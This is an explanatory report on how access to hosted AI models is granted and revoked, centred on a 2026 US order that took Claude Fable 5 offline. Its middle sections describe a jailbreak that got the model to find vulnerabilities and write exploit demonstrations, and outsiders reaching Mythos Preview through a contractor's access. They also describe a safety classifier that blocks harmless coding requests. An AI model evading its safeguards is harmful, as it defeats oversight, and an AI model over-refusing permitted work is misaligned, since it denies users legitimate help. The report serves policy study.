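# Who can revoke access to AI systems and who counts as a legitimate user

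## How access to an AI model is granted and withdrawn

Most people who use a large AI model send requests over the internet to a copy in a data centre rather than holding a copy themselves. They can do so only as long as the companies involved in providing access, and the governments with power over those companies, allow it. Revocation is the withdrawal of access that a user already had. A company may close an account, disable a model or end a service, sometimes on its own judgement and sometimes because a government has told it to. Most revocations are based on an eligibility rule, which determines who may use the system. The rule may depend on a user's location, citizenship, profession, age or past conduct, or on who owns the user's employer.

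The developer is the company that trains a model and sets the terms for its use. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Many developers keep the weights to themselves and sell access through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to a model on someone else's computers. Because these users never receive the weights, their access can be revoked.

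Other companies usually stand between the developer and the user. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) lists cloud providers, model providers, application builders, business users and consumers, and notes that one firm often fills several of these roles. OpenAI is a research lab, a model provider and the operator of a chatbot, so a person using ChatGPT deals with a single company for most of the supply chain. The points of control are easier to see when more companies are involved.

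### The path of one request

Suppose an employee of an insurance firm asks a drafting app to shorten a letter. The app's maker has no model of its own, so it buys access through an intermediary, a service that passes requests to a developer's model. The intermediary sends the letter to the developer's API or to a cloud company that hosts the model, where specialised chips holding the model's weights produce the answer.

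The app's maker deals most directly with the employee. It has the employee's login, probably an email address and a payment record, and can lock the account immediately.

Intermediaries pass on much less information. Vercel, one such intermediary, asks app makers in its documentation, *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, to attach a code of at most 64 characters for each end user, such as a scrambled version of an internal user number, and to leave out all personal information. DuckDuckGo, which passes prompts to the models of several developers, removes the user's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), so that prompts appear to come from DuckDuckGo. An intermediary can still inspect the requests it forwards. OpenRouter, which routes requests to many models, screens them in transit for child sexual abuse material and may keep flagged content for human review. It can also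 cancel a customer's key, which cuts off access to the model for everyone who uses that customer's app.

The developer sees the prompt and an account, but the account often belongs to the app's maker or the intermediary. Some of the developer's controls act immediately, while others take days. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, OpenAI can hold back a response while it runs an extra check and stop the request before any text appears. If an organisation's requests repeatedly look hazardous, OpenAI returns errors, sends a warning email and, if the requests continue past a set period (usually seven days), stops the organisation's access to GPT-5. The number of people affected can depend on whether the app sends a separate identifier for each user. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that, for models with strong hacking skills, a business that sends these identifiers may lose access only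 for the suspicious user, after human review and warnings, while one that sends none may temporarily lose access for all its users.

If the request goes to a cloud company instead, the developer may see none of it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells other companies' models through a service called Amazon Bedrock. AWS's *Data protection* page states that AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer has no access to logs or prompts. AWS itself uses automated systems to look for abuse, asks the customer for an explanation by email, and may suspend a customer who does not answer or will not comply, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* page. Vercel also sends its code for the end user to Bedrock, but presumably only AWS could act on it there.

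Cloud companies know their direct customers fairly well. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) found that they already collect names, billing addresses, card data, IP addresses, device identifiers and times of access. They may also add their own rules to the model developer's. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of the controls that large vendors offer at the point of use, found that Google's cloud platform checks images that customers send to Anthropic's models, in addition to Anthropic's own filters. For certain models, the platform also logs prompts and responses for 60 days, regardless of the developer's own practice. Customers therefore have to satisfy both Google's rules and the developer's, and Ansari notes that they can neither configure nor appeal the platform's additions.

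Finally, access depends on the chips that run the model. Whoever runs the data centre can switch off the machines, but that stops the model for every user who depends on them, not just for one person such as the insurance employee. A chip maker ordinarily has no part in handling requests once it has sold the chips. Ansari's earlier work on hardware lists off-switches inside the chip as a possible control.

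According to *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), each party in such a chain can generally see and control only the component it manages. This complicates revocation, because the company that knows the user best has no control over the model, while the companies that do control it know the user only as a code or a billing record. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) audited the position of a business that rents a hosted model. The business controls its own case data and can log inputs and outputs, but it has no access to the weights, and the vendor may change the model it serves. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes that no single entity controls the whole chain.

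### Five acts that look alike

Every revocation looks the same to the insurance employee, because in each case the requests stop working. Five different acts can cause this, and they differ in whom they affect and who can reverse them.

Closing an account affects one person or organisation and leaves the model available to everyone else, but an organisation can include many users. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic shut out a company with more than 60 accounts. The company complained publicly that it had received no explanation and could appeal only through a Google form. Anthropic later restored the service. The cause appears to have been a false alarm, probably from an automated system, though this is the reporter's inference.

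Disabling a model for everyone leaves all accounts open, and customers can normally switch to the developer's other models. Developers routinely disable models when they retire old versions. Ansari notes that OpenAI announces retirements by email and allows a transition period. A government order can also make a model unavailable to everyone, as a US order did in 2026 when it took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline.

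Region blocking denies access to users based on where they are. OpenAI limits free access to a list of supported countries, and Anthropic's contracts include a policy on supported regions. People easily confuse region blocking with a setting for where requests are processed. Anthropic's API lets customers choose between processing in the United States and processing anywhere, but this choice doesn't affect who may send requests. Ansari adds to the confusion by grouping both under "jurisdiction-bounded inference".

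Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic must give a business customer 30 days' notice to end a contract for Anthropic's own convenience or for a serious breach that the customer fails to cure. It may end the contract immediately if it reasonably believes that the law forbids the service. When the maker of the drafting app loses its contract, the insurance employee also loses the model, without having broken any rule. A separate clause lets Anthropic suspend service with no fixed notice period, which weakens the protection of the 30 days. The grounds for suspension include a suspected violation, an attack on the service and a material increase in the cost of providing it. Anthropic promises reasonable efforts to give written notice of a suspension and accepts no liability for the customer's losses.

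Stopping the underlying computing service has the widest effect. Anthropic's terms allow it to suspend its customers if any vendor suspends or ends Anthropic's own use of a product it needs. A developer can therefore lose access itself, and its customers then lose access through a decision that neither they nor the developer had a say in.

### Copies outside the developer's reach

In all five cases, someone other than the user runs the model or the machines. A customer, such as a military, might instead install the weights on its own network with no outside connection. The developer then receives no requests or logs and cannot shut the model down remotely. It can refuse to deliver the next version or go to court over the contract, but the installed copy keeps working in the meantime.

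A developer has even less control over an open-weight model, one whose weights it publishes for download, because it does not know who has the model and has no customer relationship to end. Bedrock is a halfway case because the developer cannot enter the accounts where its model runs, but AWS can still cut off access by suspending a customer.

Ansari has tried to measure how much control remains in such settings. The survey covers twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and restricting the use of a model, fifteen of which rely on technology that at least one major vendor already has in production. Ansari rates thirteen as adequate against an ordinary user with few resources. Against a state that runs the model on its own machines, Ansari rates none as adequate, three as partial protection and seventeen as inadequate. Account checks, filters and usage limits are part of a platform, which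 a state hosting its own copy does not use.

The scores should be treated with some caution because they rest on vendors' documentation from May 2026 and largely on one author's judgement. A second rater checked the readiness ratings of seven mechanisms and agreed exactly on five. The partial marks also look generous for an isolated copy. Usage limits received one because a state would still need a commercial platform to reach commercial scale, but an isolated network may not be meant to reach that scale. The main finding hardly depends on the scoring, though, because a control on a server cannot act on requests that never reach it.

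### Rules about who may use a model, and the checks behind them

Some eligibility rules are much easier to apply than others. Rules based on location are easy to apply because the provider already has an IP address and a billing address. Rules based on past conduct are also easy to apply, provided that someone keeps logs and each person keeps the same identifier. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, suggests restricting users who often trigger safety monitors. But such restrictions depend on identifying users reliably. OpenAI reminds app makers that blocking a user works only if that user cannot simply open a new account.

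To establish a user's age or nationality, a provider must either check a document or take the user's word. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* set a minimum age of 18, and OpenAI's *Privacy policy* mentions information that users give to OpenAI or its vendor to establish their identity or age. Nationality matters mainly because of export controls, which are laws that restrict supplying a technology to foreign countries or persons without a licence. US law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, known as a deemed export. A provider can confirm a user's nationality from a passport but not from an address.

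Checking a user's profession takes more work, because the provider has to assess what the user intends to do as well as who they are. OpenAI's trusted-access programme for cybersecurity gives vetted users capabilities or lighter safeguards that the public does not get. Each approval covers only a particular person or service, organisation, project, model and product. OpenAI states that verifying identity does not by itself give a user access to the specialist models.

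Ownership may be the hardest criterion to establish. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organisation that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions such as China, wherever the organisation operates. To apply the rule, someone has to trace shareholdings through parent companies and find out where each is headquartered.

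The usual answer to these difficulties is know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which the provider verifies a customer's identity, ownership and purpose before giving service. Banks developed the practice to combat money laundering and the financing of terrorism, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes it for large-scale computing power. The US banking rule, cited in *How to Count AIs* (2026), requires only procedures that give a bank a reasonable belief that it knows each customer's true identity. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) outlined a version for cloud companies, in which customers would provide proof of incorporation and a broad statement of purpose, and would face closer scrutiny if the source of their money was unclear.

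*Governing Through the Cloud* judged identity checks of this kind feasible, partly because few customers rent enough computing power to run the most advanced AI systems at scale. That argument applies less well to an API, where, as Ansari observes, the provider receives a huge number of small requests, many of them from software. All four vendors in Ansari's survey can link requests to an account, but Ansari distinguishes this from full KYC. Matching the check to the model's capabilities is one way to keep the burden proportionate. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes anonymous use for deliberately limited systems, registration for stronger ones, and vetting of organisations and purposes for frontier systems.

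A rule about who may use a model can be no more precise than the check used to enforce it. Suppose a rule bars citizens of one country, but the provider can check only IP addresses and billing addresses. The provider would admit a citizen of that country who lives in Chicago and block a Canadian who works in that country's capital, so it would be enforcing a rule about location rather than citizenship. To enforce the written rule, it would need to see every user's passport, including those of people who use the model through another company's app and whom it knows only by a code. If it cannot do that in time, the only sure way to comply is to block everyone.

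### Five questions for every case

Revocations range from one person's chatbot account to a model with users in many countries. Five questions make them comparable.

1. Who could cut access? Several parties usually could, and the one that acted may have done so on another's orders.
2. Who counted as a legitimate user, and under whose rule? A developer, a cloud company and a government may each apply a different one to the same person.
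3. How did anyone verify that? The answer may be a passport, a card number or nothing beyond the user's word.
4. What notice and appeal existed? Practice varies widely even within one company. OpenAI lets customers ask its support staff to lift a cybersecurity restriction before a seven-day period ends, yet when it blocks an individual identifier for a serious violation, it says that it cannot currently unblock it.
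5. Where did cut-off users go, and what did they lose by moving? A move to another provider, model or supply route is a substitution, and it can be expensive even when a good alternative exists. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) points to applications built around the quirks of one model, which may be costly to transplant to another.

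## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Hindustan Times' *In a first, Anthropic pulls two key AI models*, this was apparently the first time a leading AI company had taken a public model offline on the government's instructions.

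### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 went on general release with strong safeguards against misuse, particularly hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of prompting the model that defeats its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. At least five other companies contacted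 officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, cited a "national security threat" without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

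Talks between the company and the government began that weekend and were at an impasse by the following Tuesday. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to more than 100 US institutions, as Semafor first reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide through its own products on 1 July. Customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms had to wait longer, but Anthropic promised to restore their access as quickly as possible.

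### The export-control letter

Lutnick acted through an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, can use such a letter to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation. Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the breadth of this order was unprecedented.

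Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the main requirement. Until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. Lutnick explained how to apply and warned of civil and criminal penalties for noncompliance.

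The letter cited two legal grounds, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Mayer Brown. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for this worry. But the regulation concerns a defined set of countries, and the firm knows of no precedent for using it against every foreign person.

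The deemed-export rule extended the order to people inside the United States. Under the rule, a release to a foreign person counts as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. If using Fable 5 counts as a release, a French engineer working in Chicago on a temporary visa needs a licence just as a user in Paris does. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, along with companies and other bodies incorporated elsewhere. The term "foreign national", which Anthropic and most reporters used, is somewhat misleading because a French citizen with US permanent residency falls outside the rule.

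It is doubtful, though, that using a model over the internet is an export at all. Fable 5's users receive only its answers, not the weights or the source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access, and Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS did not already have that power. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 applied only to weights. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) describes the rule as covering the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would scrap the rule.

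The government could defend its position in two ways. Harvard Law Review considers an argument from distillation, in which a foreign laboratory trains its own model on another model's answers. If enough questions can extract a model's abilities, access might amount to a slow release of the technology. But the regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the deemed-export rule, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein raises a more promising argument, that some of the model's answers, which users plainly receive, could themselves be controlled technology. The law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, which include equipment and software for cyberattacks. But this argument best supports a control on dangerous answers, and Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole. To justify the wider ban,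 Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers.

The government never published the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June, four days after users lost access. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their rules. The public learned which laws Lutnick had cited from a leak, and has not seen the assessment that led him to apply them to these two models.

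### The government's reasons

Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. In the letter, Lutnick named this risk but gave no evidence for it and did not explain what those users might do with the models.

David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, gave a fuller explanation on social media the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* summarises his account that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He said that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the control "reluctantly"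 after Amodei refused. Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon", and said that the administration wanted Fable 5 back on general release once Anthropic had fixed it.

An official also responded to the charge that the administration had singled out one company, telling Axios that it did not regard other models as national security threats because none exceeded the bar that Mythos had set. The official said that any model at that level would have to go through the administration first so that the government could strengthen its defences. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said that the government would not have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

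Part of this case rests on Anthropic's own statements. The company had repeatedly said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release, and Fable 5 was such a model with safeguards added. If the safeguards failed badly enough, the public would have the model that Anthropic had decided to withhold. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* similarly argues that easy jailbreaks could create risks large enough that the government would intervene if another technology posed them.

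Officials had begun to distrust Anthropic before Amazon's report. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that the administration had approved 111 organisations for access to an earlier version of Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a global telecoms company once the government asked. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, so Amazon's report may have brought forward a decision that parts of the government already wanted. Some observers instead suspected retaliation, because Anthropic was in a separate dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

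### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic mainly argued that the jailbreak unlocked nothing that weaker models couldn't already do. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models.

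Kimi K2.7 is the most significant item on this list because it is an open-weight model from a Chinese company. If an attacker can do the same work with a model that is free to download, taking Fable 5 offline does little to stop them.

Anthropic ran the test itself, however, and had a large commercial interest in the result. Its published account omits success rates and the number of attempts each model needed. The comparison also covers only what Amazon's researchers produced. It supports the claim that their report showed no abilities unique to Mythos, but a more determined attacker might have taken the same jailbreak further. Anthropic replies that the jailbreak unlocked only requests in a "safety margin", which are probably harmless but which it blocks as a precaution.

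Some outside support comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. She read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. In the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, she said the researchers had worked with known flaws and with code in which they had deliberately planted flaws. Anthropic had given her the report, and her comments are based on it, not on a new test of the models.

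The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the government's own testing body. When a congresswoman asked the head of BIS in July whether his bureau had analysed the models itself, he said that was CAISI's job. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and it fits poorly with the government's account. Both accounts could be true, since CAISI might have found the safeguards strong overall and still considered the model dangerous if they failed, but outsiders can't tell without a published assessment.

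### Congress and the courts

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick for a justification on 18 June. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026) contains twelve questions. The members asked what the factual basis was for the military-intelligence finding, who had carried out the technical evaluations, and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the 2018 act's interagency and public-notice process for identifying emerging technologies, what would persuade the department to restore access, and who would decide.

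They requested a reply by 26 June. It is unclear whether Lutnick ever sent one in writing, though he let Mythos 5 return to selected institutions that day. The closest to a public answer came at a House budget hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. He confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that an "is informed" letter did not require one. This partly answered the question about process, but he offered no evidence for the military-intelligence finding and no criteria for future cases.

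A court might have forced a fuller explanation. Legion LegalTech, a US company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its legal powers. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to the title of a Law360 article cited in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge ruled on whether access to a hosted model is an export.

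### Customers and allied governments during the shutdown

Fable 5's users had no warning and no transition period. Anthropic could have applied for licences, but the published parts of the letter describe no way for customers to ask for their access back. Customers could switch to Anthropic's older models that same evening, so most still had a tool to use, though a worse one. Some still claimed serious harm. Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* reports Legion's claim that each day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive. Such heavy dependence is somewhat hard to believe, since the model had been on sale for only three days.

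A group led by the security specialist Alex Stamos wrote in an open letter that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" and that no real risk justified it, according to the law firm Steptoe. But Steptoe also cites Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, who agreed with the administration and called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning".

Allied governments had no part in the decision that cut off their access. The European Union had secured access to Mythos only that month, after weeks of negotiation, and a European Commission spokesman said that the shutdown reinforced "Europe's need for technological sovereignty". India was Anthropic's second-largest consumer market, accounting for about 6% of Claude.ai use worldwide. At the G7 summit in June, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that if the US made a habit of switching models off from one day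 to the next, it would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies building on their products. The episode strengthened calls in Europe and India for alternatives to American models.

The partial return on 26 June did little for these governments, because every institution on the list was American. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls, declaring that exporting either model no longer required a licence, but these governments still had no access to Mythos 5. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for other partners, including international ones, and National Law Review found in July that only approved US institutions could use Mythos. The US government evidently kept some say over who could use the model after the licence requirement ended.

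### The terms of the return

No published agreement lists what Anthropic had to do to get its models back. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentions a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that when he withdrew the controls four days later, he referred only to BIS's evaluation of the risks of diversion "now presented" by the models. Any further detail about what Anthropic had to do comes from the company itself.

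The technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 users receive a notice and the older Opus 4.8 handles the request instead. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to all jailbreaks.

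The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so much of the burden falls on ordinary programmers. Anthropic has not published how many more requests it blocks. Users had already complained about Fable 5's safety margin, which Anthropic had set wider than for any previous model. Anthropic says the behaviour that Amazon's researchers unlocked was routine defensive work, so the fix mainly prevents something the company does not regard as dangerous.

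Anthropic also promised to give designated agencies early access to future models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, along with the models' safeguards, so that the agencies can test both. It will assign technical staff to help them and set aside computing power for the tests. It will also notify officials of significant jailbreaks and share its reports on misuse with them before publication. These commitments are voluntary and build on an executive order of 2 June, which created a voluntary scheme for sharing models before release.

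The remaining proposal is a common severity scale for jailbreaks, with four criteria. Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners because developers and governments have no agreed standard for deciding which findings are urgent.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can already do the same | Significantly speeds up even experts |
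| Breadth | Works only for narrow targets | Works for many different targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Needs specialist knowledge to obtain | Widely known and available online |

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score low for capability gain, since weaker models could do the same work, and probably low for breadth too. Anthropic made roughly this argument against the order, so the scale is not a neutral test of who was right in June. It would still have given the two sides something more specific to argue about than whether the jailbreak was "narrow" or a "cyber weapon". Officials could have said which score they disputed and given evidence.

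The draft has no published thresholds for when a developer should withdraw a model, and Commerce is not obliged to use the draft. In the 26 June letter, Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed and to alter the list of approved institutions at any time. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order's voluntary path. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the government still lacks proportionate remedies for the problems it finds. A temporary block on one type of request might have been such a remedy for Fable 5.

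### The missing nationality check

Anthropic says it shut the model down worldwide because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability* notes that blocking by location would have been easier. But that would have breached the order, because a French engineer in Chicago, for example, would still have had access.

To keep Fable 5 running for eligible users, Anthropic would have needed a document from each person before answering their next request. A US passport would have proved eligibility, but a foreign passport would not have ruled it out, because permanent residents were also eligible. Anthropic would therefore also have had to collect and examine proof of immigration status for what it described as "hundreds of millions of people".

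Checking business customers would have been even harder. Anthropic could check where a company was incorporated, but a US company may employ foreign nationals, and the order covered them too. The employer would have had to sort its staff by citizenship and tell Anthropic which logins to allow. Steptoe foresees global firms deciding by citizenship which lawyers may use which tools. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised companies to consider whether they needed internal controls on the nationality of AI users. Developers of apps built on Claude would have had to run the same checks on their own users.

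Anthropic could face criminal charges if it gave a foreigner access by mistake, whereas wrongly blocking an American would lose it revenue and goodwill. Because the order also took effect immediately, a complete shutdown was safer than partial compliance.

This explanation is more convincing for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5. Only a few organisations had Mythos 5, and some could perhaps have identified their eligible staff within days. Anthropic could also have readmitted Fable 5 customers as it verified them. It announced no such plan, possibly because it expected to settle the dispute quickly. Building a nationality check would also have required Anthropic to ask for sensitive documents to enforce a rule it considered unjustified.

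The government eventually dropped the nationality test rather than wait for someone to build a way to check nationality. The 26 June letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to the institutions named in an annex "and their foreign national employees", and to Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic can easily apply a list of named customers because it already knows who they are. Four days later Lutnick withdrew the requirement entirely. Anthropic's announcement that Fable 5 would return to users globally mentions no nationality check, so a second order in the same terms would probably take the model offline again.

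BIS used a different test in its next regulation of remote access, a November 2026 rule on renting advanced chips in data centres. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the restriction depends on where a customer company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, not on the citizenship of the people using the chips. BIS also expects exporters to obtain records of a data centre's customer checks, including who owns its customers, and to treat missing information as a warning sign they must resolve before proceeding.

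## Vetted users for models with strong hacking skills

Vetting users in advance avoids the problem that kept Fable 5 offline, but someone has to decide whom to admit. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each built a vetting programme for models with strong hacking skills, and the US government became increasingly involved in both companies' decisions.

### Giving defenders a head start

Attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user may want to fix the flaws or break into a system that runs the same code. A filter based only on the request must allow both uses or block both. Knowing who is asking gives the developer more evidence of the user's intent.

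Structured access was an early answer to this kind of problem. The developer offers a model only through an interface such as an API, so that it can control what each user does. In 2025 researchers proposed a version for cybersecurity called differential access, in which a developer uses these controls to give defenders better tools than attackers have. They argued that developers tend to decide whether to release a hacking ability based on how criminals might abuse it, without working out which defenders could safely use it.

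The proposal has three levels, which become stricter as models become more dangerous. "Promote access" is for low-risk models, and developers may release these openly and encourage defenders to adopt them. "Manage access" sorts users into tiers. In the researchers' example, makers of operating systems and large security vendors get a model with minimal safeguards. Smaller vendors and security researchers get one that will write a working demonstration of an exploit, but not a detailed plan for attacking a particular target. Everyone else gets a model with the ordinary safeguards. "Deny by default" is for models that could give a small criminal group the abilities of a nation-state, and only a few defenders may use them.

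A defender who wants access first submits an application, which may have to describe the intended use and name the staff involved. To authorise the defender, the developer runs know-your-customer (KYC) checks on the organisation's legal status and security practices, and perhaps background checks on particular people. The developer can make approval temporary, for example until the defender has fixed a specific flaw. The defender then authenticates at each login with a physical security key or, for riskier models, at a secured terminal in a controlled building. The researchers suggested that an outside body could handle authorisation, especially when the applicant competes with the developer.

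This process favours defenders who are already strong. Water utilities, schools and hospitals are frequent targets and often can't afford even basic security tools, and an attacker could gain access to the model through a poorly protected account. The researchers acknowledged that tiers might widen the gap. They recommended giving priority to defenders whose work protects others, such as software suppliers, so that a school could benefit from a patch without using the model.

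### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing was close to "deny by default". In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos 5, for defensive security work, and withheld it from the public. Fortune (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia among the first members. About 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software received access.

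On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 further members, which would bring the total to around 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware organisations among them, along with many vendors whose code other organisations rely on. Anthropic looked for organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of the new members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A small town's water utility would probably not meet this criterion, however badly it needed help. Members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they could use the model.

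Anthropic chose the members and says it did so after collaborating for several weeks with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. It did not explain how much say the government had. Officials later complained about members they had not approved, so they evidently expected a veto. Anthropic's announcement includes no application procedure, grounds for removal or appeal process.

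The expansion added organisations from more than 15 countries. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Brings Its Most Powerful Mythos AI Model To India* lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among them, and 9to5Mac (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Samsung and NATO also joined. But ten days after the announcement, the US export-control order barred foreign organisations from the newer Mythos 5, including those that had passed Anthropic's checks.

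### Unauthorised users of Mythos Preview

A group of outsiders reportedly got into Mythos Preview within weeks of its launch. Bloomberg broke the story on 21 April. The Next Web describes the group as members of a private Discord channel who gather information about unreleased AI models. One of them appears to have worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) reports that the group used this person's access, together with leaked information about Anthropic's past practices, to find the model. They had been using it regularly, though reportedly not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published.

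Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no evidence that the intrusion had gone beyond that vendor or affected its core systems. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so it probably had access, but the explanation of how it got in is less certain.

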